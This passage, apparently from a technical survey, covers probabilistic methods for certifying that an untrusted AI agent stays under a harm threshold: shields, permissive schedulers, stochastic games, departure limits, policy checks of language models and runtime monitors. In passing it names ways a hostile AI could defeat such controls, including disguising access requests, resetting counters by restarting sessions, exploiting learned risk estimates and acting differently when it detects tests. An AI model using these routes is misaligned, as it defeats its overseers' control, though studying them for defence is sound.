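Another solution is to give the AI a budget of risk to spend. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add to each state a number y, the probability of harm still allowed from there. With each action a, the AI also proposes a budget v(s′) for every possible next state, and the shield allows the proposal only if

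Σₛ′ δ(s, a)(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y.

A harm state needs a budget of 1, and every other state needs at least its own Pmin, so that the AI always has an allowed action.

Suppose the AI in the running example starts with a budget of 0.3 and requests access. It can assign 0.5 to "elevated" and 0.1 to "normal", since these average 0.3. If the request succeeds, it has exactly enough to act. If the request fails, it has 0.1 left, but rushing requires 0.2. The shield could still toss a fair coin and let the AI rush only on heads. The total probability of harm is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

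This is the same inequality that a worst-case certificate must satisfy, with budgets in place of the vectors. A certificate requires it to hold for every available action, but here the shield blocks any action that would violate it. The expected budget therefore never rises, so the probability of harm over any horizon is at most the starting budget. A hostile AI gains nothing by dividing its budget dishonestly, because the shield checks every division. However, the starting budget can't be below Pmin, so no shield can meet the threshold if even the safest policy exceeds it.

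The 2025 theorem covers only memoryless policies in the enlarged model, which would leave out an AI that uses memory. The follow-up paper *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves the guarantee for every policy that complies with the shield.

The 2025 experiments set limits of 0.001 to 0.05 on the probability of harm. The learning programs stayed within these limits both during and after training, including in a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. Learning was noticeably slower in two tasks where the quickest route was too dangerous, so the program had to find a safer one.

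The budgets and Pmin depend on the model's transition probabilities, which the 2026 study estimated from 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. With few samples, shields built on the best single estimates often exceeded the required limit. Shields built on ranges with 95% overall confidence stayed within it but earned lower rewards, and in one task the smallest samples gave ranges too wide to build any shield. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the evidence that the limit holds for rare harms comes from the proof rather than the experiments.

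### How much a shield has to block

Heck and colleagues measured how much safety restricts the allowed actions. They built a shield from logs of an AI's behaviour, starting with only the safest actions and then adding the logged choices one at a time. They kept each addition only if the worst case over everything the shield then allowed was still within the threshold. The guarantee therefore covers any policy run under the shield, not just the one that produced the logs.

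The table gives results for two agents trained without regard to safety. "Pmin shield" is a variant of the Jansen design that compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

| Shield | Drone delivery, threshold 0.2: harm | Actions allowed | Power management, threshold 0.05: harm | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
| blocks every avoidable risk | 0 | 21% | 0 | 77% |
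| Pmin shield | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
| built from logs | 0.200 | 66% | 0.050 | 85% |

The Pmin shield blocked nothing in either case and left both agents over the threshold. For the drone, the shield built from logs allowed about three times as many actions as the strictest one.

Heck and colleagues show that updating such a shield during a run, to make a safe choice available immediately, can break the guarantee even if every version of the shield is safe by itself. In the two-room example, the shield would allow the button in whichever room the AI entered. Updating between runs avoids the problem.

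### Permissive schedulers

A *permissive scheduler*, or multi-strategy, assigns each state a set of allowed actions. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) describes how to search for one that allows as much as possible, on the condition that every scheduler using only the allowed actions meets a given requirement. An analyst can assign a penalty for blocking each action, so that the search avoids blocking the most useful ones.

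In one example, a robot must reach a goal in at most five moves on average, and another robot may get in its way. The best plan averages 3.5 moves, but the five-move limit allows two different first moves, provided the robot then follows the right route from wherever it lands. The limit holds whichever of the two moves the robot picks and whatever the other robot does.

Finding the most permissive solution is NP-hard, though checking a given one is easy because the allowed actions form an ordinary, smaller MDP. Gross and three colleagues used this kind of check in 2022 for a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge. They let the taxi take any action that its trained policy would take at any fuel level with the same gauge reading, then computed the best and worst cases of the resulting MDP.

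*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the search to uncertain probabilities and handles models with hundreds of thousands of states. In one example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. Only the fast route is allowed if each probability may be off by 0.1, but the slower route is also allowed if the error is at most 0.05. Better measurements can therefore give an AI more freedom at the same level of safety.

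Their schedulers are memoryless, so for a certificate with a horizon, the analyst should first add the number of remaining steps to the state.

### Trusting the shield

Using a shield means trusting a smaller and usually simpler mechanism instead of the AI. Every action has to pass through the shield, which must correctly identify both the action and the current state. If the AI can disguise a request for access as ordinary work, limiting the number of access requests achieves nothing.

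The shield should count requests per task or account, and store the count where the AI can't change it. Otherwise, an AI that can restart its session may get a fresh allowance of requests, and a second copy of the AI may get its own allowance.

When the shield blocks an action, whatever it does instead must also be safe. Refusing a command is harmless in many programs, but not if doing nothing can cause harm.

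A shield that is a neural network brings back the original problem. In *ProSh* (2025), the formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned component that estimates risk. That may be acceptable for a robot in training, but a hostile AI would look for situations where the estimate is wrong. Bengio and colleagues' method has a similar gap, because they leave open how to estimate the necessary probabilities accurately. For an untrusted AI, a short program with a lookup table is a better shield than one that relies on learned estimates.

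### Limiting what the AI can see

An analyst can exclude schedulers that use information the AI lacks by modelling the system as a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP). A POMDP adds an observation for each state and requires the scheduler to choose each action using only its own actions and observations so far. The calculation still accounts for the possibility that the AI infers much of the hidden state from patterns in its observations.

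In the version of the running example with fragile tasks, hiding which tasks are fragile lowers the three-step bound from 0.592 to 0.425 without removing any of the AI's actions.

Tightening the bound this way takes more computation. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. All known exact methods for such problems can take exponential time.

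The number of possible plans grows quickly because the AI's next action may depend on everything it has observed. With three actions and two possible observations per step, there are 3 deterministic plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and about 14 million for four. Solvers discard most of these, but in the worst case too many remain.

But an upper bound doesn't need an exact solution. The analyst can assume that the state is hidden from the AI for the first few steps and fully visible after that. Extra information can't lower the maximum, so the result is still a valid upper bound. In the ten-round guessing game, hiding the coins for three rounds lowers the bound from 1 to 1/8, and hiding them for all ten gives the exact value. The analyst can stop adding hidden steps once the bound is below the threshold.

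Access controls can support the claim that the information is hidden from the AI, but the evidence must also cover indirect channels such as response times. The AI's own statement that it can't see the information doesn't count as evidence.

### When the environment is not the AI's ally

A stochastic game can model part of the environment as the AI's opponent, rather than assuming that all of it helps the AI. Backward induction then takes the maximum in states where the AI chooses and the minimum in states where the opponent chooses. With a deadline, this takes about as long as solving an MDP of the same size.

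The bound of 0.5 holds however the administrator decides on access requests, but the game's bound of 0.2 holds only if the administrator refuses every request. If the administrator is a program, the operator can install this strategy from the game, and it in effect serves as a shield.

Between these extremes, the operator can assume, for example, that the administrator refuses the AI's requests with probability at least 0.9 after every history. The bound over k steps is then 0.5 − 0.3·0.9^(k−1), or 0.257 for three steps and 0.384 for ten. The assumption has to hold even for the most persuasive request the AI can write.

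The opponent must also be able to observe whatever its strategy depends on. In these games, both players usually see the whole state, but a human supervisor may not notice that the AI has obtained access until it acts. In that case, a bound that relies on the supervisor reacting to that access is too low.

An analyst can assign probabilities, or ranges of probabilities, to events that no one chooses, such as network delays, if measurements support them and the AI can't influence the events. Without such evidence, the analyst can safely assume that these events happen in whatever way makes the unsafe outcome most likely, though this gives a looser bound.

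### Limiting how often the AI departs from safe work

All the restrictions so far concern the AI's surroundings. An operator could instead assume that the AI usually behaves well. The operator would choose one safe action for each state, here working in "normal" and releasing access in "elevated", and assume that *after every history*, the AI does anything else with probability at most q.

In each round of backward induction, let A be the value of the safe action and B the highest value of any other action. The new value of the state is

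(1 − q)·A + q·max(A, B).

With q = 0.01, the bound for three steps falls from 0.425 to 0.0059. The worst scheduler rushes whenever it departs, so its probability of causing harm is 0.2 × (1 − 0.99³). The bound is 0.0070 if the AI is careful only until it has access and the limit does not apply in "elevated".

The assumption helps most where a single action could be disastrous. For an AI that can delete the production database, the limit lowers the three-step bound from nearly 1 to at most 0.03.

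The advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. At 100 steps, the bound in the running example is 0.127. Without a deadline, it is 0.5, the same as without any limit, because an AI that rarely requests access and rarely acts will still do both eventually.

### Why a test average is not enough

Suppose an AI departs from safe work in 1% of its decisions during testing. It might depart with probability 0.01 at every decision, or it might behave perfectly on 99 tasks out of 100 and follow the worst scheduler whenever the task mentions an urgent deadline. The average in testing would be much the same for both. But for an operator whose tasks are all urgent, the second AI causes harm with probability 0.425, about 70 times the bound of 0.0059.

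A limit on the AI's average number of departures would give almost the same bound as a limit on every history, provided it held in deployment. If the AI were certain to make at most 0.03 departures per run on average there, the probability of harm over three steps would be at most 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006. But a test average describes only the mixture of histories in the test. The operator's tasks may be a different mixture, someone may choose them to provoke the AI, and an AI that recognises tests can behave differently in them.

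Testing each history separately is impractical for most systems. To show with 95% confidence that the AI departs with probability at most 0.01 after a given history, an operator needs about 300 trials from that history with no departures. If a history contains 20 yes-or-no observations, there are about a million histories to test. Covering them all without trials would require analyzing the policy itself.

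The operator can enforce the limit instead. Dräger and colleagues also allow permissive schedulers to choose the set of allowed actions at random. In their example, a robot is allowed to go either east or south with probability 0.5, only south with probability 0.3 and only east with probability 0.2. Whatever it does when both directions are allowed, it goes east with probability at most 0.7.

The same device can limit departures from the safe action. At each step, a random draw made outside the AI permits any other action with probability 0.01. The bound of 0.0059 then holds for every policy, as long as the AI can't predict later draws or try again within the same step. But the gate also blocks 99% of an honest AI's requests for access, so it suits actions that the AI seldom needs. For other actions, a limit on departures remains an assumption about the AI, and the certificate is no more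 reliable than the evidence for that assumption.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it assumes | What would support the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or rationing actions | The AI can't bypass the mechanism, disguise an action or reset the counter | Proofs and attack tests of the permission system, with the counter stored out of the AI's reach |
| Shield or permissive scheduler | The same, and the shield reads the state correctly, has a safe replacement for blocked actions and uses sound probabilities | Simple verified code, plus probability ranges that cover a hostile AI |
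| Hiding information | No channel reveals the hidden part of the state | Access controls and measurements of indirect channels such as timing |
| Stochastic game | The opponent follows the assumed strategy and sees what the strategy requires | Software that the operator controls, or error rates measured against the strongest available attacks |
| Limit on departures, assumed | After every history, the AI departs from safe work with probability at most q | An analysis of the policy that covers every history; a test average is not enough |
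| Limit on departures, enforced | The AI can't bypass or predict the random gate | Proofs and tests of the gate, with randomness that the AI can't read or influence |

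## When is it better to verify the policy itself?

If a neural network policy is memoryless and the task is small, a program can cover every history by querying the policy for its action in each state it can reach. These actions give an induced Markov chain, which has one probability of harm instead of a range from Pmin to Pmax.

### Building the chain

The program starts from the initial state of the MDP and works outwards:

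1. Give the state to the policy and record the action it returns.
2. Look up that action in the MDP, and add each possible next state to the chain with its probability.
3. Repeat both steps for every new state, except those where the outcome is already settled, such as harm.
4. When no new states appear, calculate the probability of harm.

Write π(s) for the action the policy takes in state s, and hᵢ(s) for its probability of causing harm within i steps from s. As before, harm states have the value 1, and h₀ is 0 everywhere else. For other states,

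hᵢ(s) = Σₛ′ δ(s, π(s))(s′) · hᵢ₋₁(s′).

This is backward induction without the maximum, since each state has only one action left.

Suppose the AI in the running example always requests access in "normal" and releases it in "elevated". The program queries the policy in "normal" and adds "elevated". It then queries the policy in "elevated", finds that releasing leads back to "normal", and stops. Neither state is a harm state, so the probability of harm is 0 at every horizon. The program never uses the table's numbers for rushing or acting, so the result holds even if those numbers are wrong.

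In 2022, Gross and three colleagues introduced COOL-MC, a tool that automates this procedure for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. COOL-MC uses only the policy's outputs, so it works with a neural network of any design. It passes the finished chain to Storm for the final calculation.

The chain can be much smaller than the MDP because it leaves out every state that the policy never reaches. One taxi model has 8,576 states, but the trained policy reaches only 252 of them. The reduction is smaller when random events can take the system to almost any state. In a task with two obstacles to avoid on a 10 × 10 grid, the policy can reach all one million combinations of positions, so the chain has only 7% fewer states than the MDP. But it has only a quarter of the transitions, because it keeps one action per state. Storm ran out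 of memory on the MDP but could analyse the chain. On a 12 × 12 grid, the analysis of the chain failed too.

Gross later used COOL-MC for the sepsis and bridge policies, but his study of platelet ordering shows most clearly what the method adds to a worst-case bound. Platelets, a component of donated blood, last only about five days, so a blood bank must keep ordering them without knowing how many patients will need them. Gross trained a network to place the orders in a model based on a Dutch regional blood bank. The full MDP has about 1.7 million states, and the chain has 5,209.

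The trained policy runs out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days) with probability 0.029, which meets a threshold of 0.05. The worst-case bound is 1, because a policy that never orders anything runs out as soon as the existing stock has expired. At the other extreme, Pmin is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the trained policy is far from the safest possible one. (A policy that only tries to avoid shortages might waste a lot of blood, though.)

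The chain can also show how harm happens. In about half of the shortages, the stock went straight from five or more units to none, so a low-stock alarm would give no warning of them.

### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, extends COOL-MC to language models. For each state, the program writes a prompt that describes the task and the current state and asks for the name of one action. A parser turns the answer into an action, or substitutes a default if it can't. The policy is therefore

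π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

where I writes the prompt, f is the language model and O is the parser. The researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer.

They used three tasks. In the taxi task, the model had to reach a petrol station before running out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, it had to cross a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the stock-market task, it had to increase its capital without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with no deadline.

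| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The zero results need careful interpretation. Mistral never falls through the ice because it never gets far. Its chain has only four states, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven. DeepSeek's taxi result includes two answers that weren't valid actions, so the default action may partly explain the zero. An operator should calculate the probability of finishing the task as well as the probability of harm, and deploy the same prompt and parser that the check used.

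These were small open models of the time, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. In a November 2026 study, Gross had two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write out the weights of a small policy network as numbers. On Frozen Lake, each of the six resulting networks reached the goal with probability 0.822, the highest any policy can achieve.

Speed is a more lasting problem, since the program has to query the language model in every reachable state. Building a chain of 17 states with DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours, because the model reasons at length before answering. Llama took about a second per state in the stock-market task. At that rate, with one query at a time, a chain as large as the platelet chain would take about an hour and a half, and a chain of a million states would take nearly 12 days.

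### Memory and randomness

The method assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same model state. An agent that keeps a conversation or a notes file may violate this assumption. Suppose the AI in the running example chooses "work" on its first step and then follows the worst scheduler. If the program queries the AI in "normal" without giving it a transcript, the AI returns "work". The resulting chain has a single state and a harm probability of 0, but the AI causes harm within three steps with probability 0.35.

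Adding the transcript to the state fixes this but requires far more queries. If every action has two possible results, there are about a million different transcripts after 20 steps, and each needs its own query. The worst-case bound doesn't require the transcript because the highest probability of harm from a state doesn't depend on how the AI got there.

The state must also contain everything else the AI sees. A worst-case bound can use one "normal" state for thousands of real situations because it allows the AI to choose differently in each. But if a policy check queries the AI only once for "normal", the result shows its choice in only one of those situations.

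Randomness causes a similar problem. If an AI chooses "work" 99% of the time and "rush" 1%, a single query will probably return "work", and the calculated probability of harm will be 0, although the true probability over 100 steps is 0.127. The program could instead include each action with its probability, but Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb couldn't read those probabilities from the software they used to run the models. One could estimate them from repeated queries, but the result would then hold only with some statistical confidence.

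A language model run through a cloud service may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks its most likely next word. Having the language model write a small network, as in Gross's 2026 study, avoids this problem. Two runs may produce different networks, but each network doesn't change once written, so anyone can repeat the check on it and get the same result.

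When its assumptions hold, the policy check has a major advantage over ordinary testing. A repeatable, memoryless policy can't behave well during verification and badly afterwards if it receives exactly the same inputs both times. But even adding today's date to the deployment prompt would remove this protection.

### When a result stops applying

Unlike a worst-case bound, a policy check stops being valid when the AI changes, because a new model, a new prompt or even a small edit to the weights produces a different policy.

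In one of Gross's 2026 runs, a network had to complete two taxi jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. The original network met this requirement with probability 1. DeepSeek then edited the weights to correct individual decisions. This raised the usual measure of accuracy, the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action, from 37.9% to 98.4%. But the edited network met the requirement with probability 0, which only a new check revealed.

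Changing the task can have the same effect. Six networks all completed two taxi jobs with probability 1. When the task had a third job, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check could not have found these failures, because the two-job chain ends before reaching the states where those two networks fail.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructs simple state machines from records of what agents did. On one customer-service benchmark, a single machine fitted the behaviour of four different models perfectly, and its structure seemed to depend more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model. However, two models with the same possible routes can take a dangerous one at very different rates. The finding is therefore stronger evidence for repeating the check when the prompt or tools change than for skipping it when the model changes.

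New tools can also invalidate the worst-case bound, since they may add actions to the MDP. The operator then has to recalculate both results.

### Learning a model from observed behaviour

Querying every state is impossible for most language-model agents, so some researchers record what an agent does and use the records to build a model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another and turns the counts into a Markov chain. While the agent runs, a monitor uses the chain to estimate the probability of staying safe, and intervenes if the estimate falls below a limit.

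In simulated household tasks without the monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. When the monitor responded by adding a warning to the agent's prompt, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, 2.6% of runs were unsafe, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks.

For a self-driving system, the monitor's longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but at that setting it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the setting with no false alarms, warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation.

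*ProbGuard* also includes a statistical guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the probability calculated from the learned chain is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household agent needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task, for an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence. They used 30 runs per task, which they say is too few to certify anything. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 20, there is about a one-in-five chance that it won't happen in any of 30 runs.

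Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only sampling error. It holds only if the agent's behaviour depends solely on the chosen facts and the agent and its tasks stay the same. An ε of 0.1 is also too large for strict thresholds, since the true probability of harm could be 0.1 when the estimate is 0.

The assumption about memory is partly testable. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a program that fits a chain to an agent's records and checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the current state alone. On 15 sets of artificial records with this kind of memory, the check detected it every time, while a test based only on how long successful runs took never did. The paper does not apply the method to raw records from real agents. Because the check looks back only one extra step, it could also miss an agent that reacts to something it read 50 steps earlier.

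*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP instead of a Markov chain. It logs each state, action and result while the agent works, updates the transition probabilities, and regularly uses Storm to compute values such as Pmax. Koohestani demonstrates it on an agent that repairs software bugs, using states that a developer defines by hand.

This Pmax covers only actions that the agent has already taken, because the learned MDP contains no others. It isn't a worst-case bound, since the agent could still take a dangerous action it hasn't tried yet. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification can't prove anything about paths that nobody has observed. A worst-case certificate must cover every action that the agent's permissions allow, whether or not the agent has taken it.

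There is still little work of this kind. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only *ProbGuard* has a probabilistic basis, and *AgentGuard* is the only other example they name. Their count is a little low. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten apparently eligible papers that the first search had missed, including *AgentGuard*. Their list also lacks the study by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, and *SafetyDrift* (2026). *SafetyDrift* fits a chain to agents' observable actions and finds that the point of no return depends on the type of task. But none of these methods bounds harm over every action a language-model agent could take.

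### Choosing between the two

An operator should start with the worst-case bound if the MDP is small enough to solve, because a policy check is useful only when the threshold lies between Pmin and Pmax. Even then, the operator can first try to tighten the bound by restricting the policy's actions or information, since the tighter bound will still hold after the next policy update.

If the bound remains too high, a policy check is worth doing when all of these hold:

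- the policy's action depends only on what the model's state contains;
- the same input always produces the same action, or the operator knows the probability of each action;
- the operator controls the model version, prompt, parser and tools, and can repeat the check whenever one of them changes;
- the chain is small enough to build.

The platelet policy meets these conditions, but a typical coding agent, with a long transcript and a supplier that updates the model without notice, meets none. For such an agent, a learned chain can be a useful alarm, but the operator should rely on limiting what the agent can do. When the MDP is too large to solve but the policy's chain is not, as in the obstacle task, checking the policy may be the only way to get an exact result.

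Using both the worst-case bound and a policy check makes sense when the operator can briefly tolerate more risk than in normal use. Suppose the operator in the running example requires a harm probability of at most 0.01 over three steps in normal use, but will accept 0.25 while checking a new model. The current AI always chooses to work, and a policy check confirms that its probability of harm is 0. When the supplier releases an update, that result no longer applies. Until the new version passes its own check, the operator can block access requests and rely on the worst-case bound of 0.2.

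The two methods can also be used together permanently. Building the chain produces a list of the policy's action in every reachable state, and a shield can block any other action. If the shield stops the run whenever the AI proposes a different action, and stopping is safe, the worst-case harm probability under the shield equals the harm probability from the policy check. The AI can then have memory, choose actions at random or change after an update without invalidating the result. But if such a list is practical, the operator could deploy it without the AI, and it is practical only for tasks much simpler than most tasks people give to language-model agents.
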